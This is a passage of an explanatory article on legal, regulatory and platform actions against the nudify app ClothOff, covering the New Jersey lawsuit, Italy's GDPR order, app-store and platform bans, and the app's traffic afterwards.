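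The complaint also alleges that several other nudify services make their images through ClothOff's API. If so, closing ClothOff's website would leave part of the business running, and switching off the API could disable several services at once. Similarly, San Francisco might close one of these services without affecting ClothOff, which supplies it. Vogt's team could test the allegation with server logs or invoices if a court ordered someone to hand them over.

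In a statement to Fox News, ClothOff said that making CSAM was "technically impossible" and that it blocked images of anyone who had not consented. It also compared the criticism to the early reaction to Photoshop.

The claim about consent is hard to believe, because software can't tell from a photo whether the person in it has agreed, and the Spanish regulators described no consent check. The claim about minors is more plausible, because software can estimate age from a face. San Francisco's decision not to sue Doe #5 over images of children is also modest evidence that ClothOff had some kind of filter by 2024. But age estimates are often wrong for teenagers, so "impossible" is much too strong. A filter added in 2024 would also be no defense in a case about a picture made in 2023.

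### Serving defendants abroad

Indicator expected the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle to the New Jersey case. A court normally can't rule against people until the plaintiff has served them. An international treaty on service covers both Belarus and the British Virgin Islands, but requests under it usually pass through government offices and can take months. The treaty doesn't apply when a defendant's address is unknown, and US judges can then allow other methods, such as email, if these are likely to reach the person.

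The company should be easier to serve than the siblings, because businesses in the British Virgin Islands must keep a registered agent there. ClothOff's statement to Fox News suggests that its operators know about the accusations, but it doesn't count as accepting service.

If the girl serves the defendants and they don't respond, she can ask for a default judgment. The judge would generally accept the factual claims in her complaint as true. She might win an order that helps her persuade US companies to stop providing services to ClothOff, although she would probably struggle to collect money in Belarus. A default judgment would be much weaker evidence of who runs the app than trial findings or bank records obtained during the case.

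In 2026, New Jersey 101.5 reported that the family was still fighting the case in court. Louk cites the case to argue that governments should take on more of these cases, since the girl had to bring two lawsuits and still faced operators hiding overseas. As a lawyer in San Francisco's case, he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the city had far more resources than one family, and it doesn't seem to have reached ClothOff's operator either.

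### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry into ClothOff in August 2025. On 1 October, it issued order no. 574 against a company in the British Virgin Islands, provisionally limiting the service's use of personal data.

A data protection authority can act without a complaint from a victim, but it has to show that the service's handling of personal data breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 6 requires a legal basis for using someone's face, such as the person's consent. Article 3 extends the law to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so a Caribbean address doesn't exempt a company.

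Article 58 provides the power to impose a provisional limit. While the limit applies, the company must stop the processing it covers, so a nudify app can't accept, alter or store the photos concerned. The simplest way to comply is to turn away users in Italy. The limit isn't a fine or a final decision, and it doesn't by itself require Italian internet providers to block the site.

The Garante used the same power against OpenAI in 2023, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month while it made changes. But OpenAI had a known address and a business in Europe to protect. A company that ignores a limit risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but that threat is much weaker against people nobody can find.

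The Garante still got further than its Spanish counterpart, which closed its file because it couldn't identify anyone responsible. The Garante could act because it had a company to address, but that doesn't prove the company controls ClothOff. The New Jersey complaint, filed two weeks later, also names a British Virgin Islands company. The order and the complaint don't necessarily confirm each other, since both the Garante and the girl's lawyers could have started from the name ClothOff gave on its site.

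It isn't clear whether ClothOff obeyed Italy's order. Its traffic was high in October 2025, but that total is worldwide, so ClothOff could have turned away every Italian visitor and still reached it. Repeated tests from an Italian internet connection over several weeks would be better evidence.

### Bans by platforms and app stores

Technology companies can act faster than courts because they can ban ClothOff for breaking their rules without proving who owns it. X, Discord, Google and YouTube have banned it, according to New Jersey 101.5, which doesn't give dates or explain what each ban covers.

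ClothOff depended on some of these companies for more than publicity. In August 2024, San Francisco alleged that Doe #5's users could log in with Google, Apple, Discord or X accounts. Removing ClothOff's posts makes the site harder to find, but a company that also blocks logins makes it harder to use, at least until the site offers another way to sign in. Another nudify site in the same lawsuit used email addresses.

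Telegram is probably more important to ClothOff than any of these four, because ClothOff's bot makes the image inside the chat. The bot was still working when the Spanish regulators tested it in May 2025. Telegram can remove a bot, but the bot's owners can open another under a slightly different name and send users the new link. A court order in the New Jersey case could require Telegram to keep looking for replacement bots.

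In July 2026, San Francisco sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that eight were in Apple's App Store and five on Google Play. These were cease-and-desist letters from the city, not court orders, although Tate's headline uses the word "ordered".

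It isn't clear that any of the 13 apps belongs to ClothOff. Even if one does, removing it would leave ClothOff's website and Telegram bot running. The letters could do more damage to services that get most of their customers through the app stores.

Victims can also ask platforms to remove individual pictures. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act, a US law signed in May 2025, has required platforms that host users' content to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim doesn't need to know which app made the picture, which avoids the hardest problem in the New Jersey case. But the law deals with copies that people have already shared and does little to stop ClothOff from making more.

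### ClothOff's traffic after these actions

ClothOff seems to have lost many of its visitors after early 2024 and then won some of them back.

| Period | Reported use of ClothOff |
|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 26.9 million visits, or about 4.5 million a month |
| November 2024 | More than 3 million users |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | Fewer than 1 million visits a month to the main address |
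| October 2025 | 1.98 million visits to the main address |

The drop came after San Francisco sued, so the suit may have contributed, perhaps by making registrars and login providers more careful. But the figures come from different sources, and the November 2024 figure counts users instead of visits. Some users may also have moved to ClothOff's other addresses or its Telegram bot.

The higher figure for October 2025, the month of both the Italian order and the New Jersey suit, is evidence against the idea that these actions were shrinking the service. News coverage might have sent curious people to the site, but ClothOff was still online.

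Around that time, Fox News wrote that ClothOff was reportedly blocked in the UK but still seemed to be available in the US. The school case that prosecutors in Almería disclosed in March 2026 suggests that pupils in Spain could still access it too, if the prosecutors identified the app correctly and the pictures were recent.
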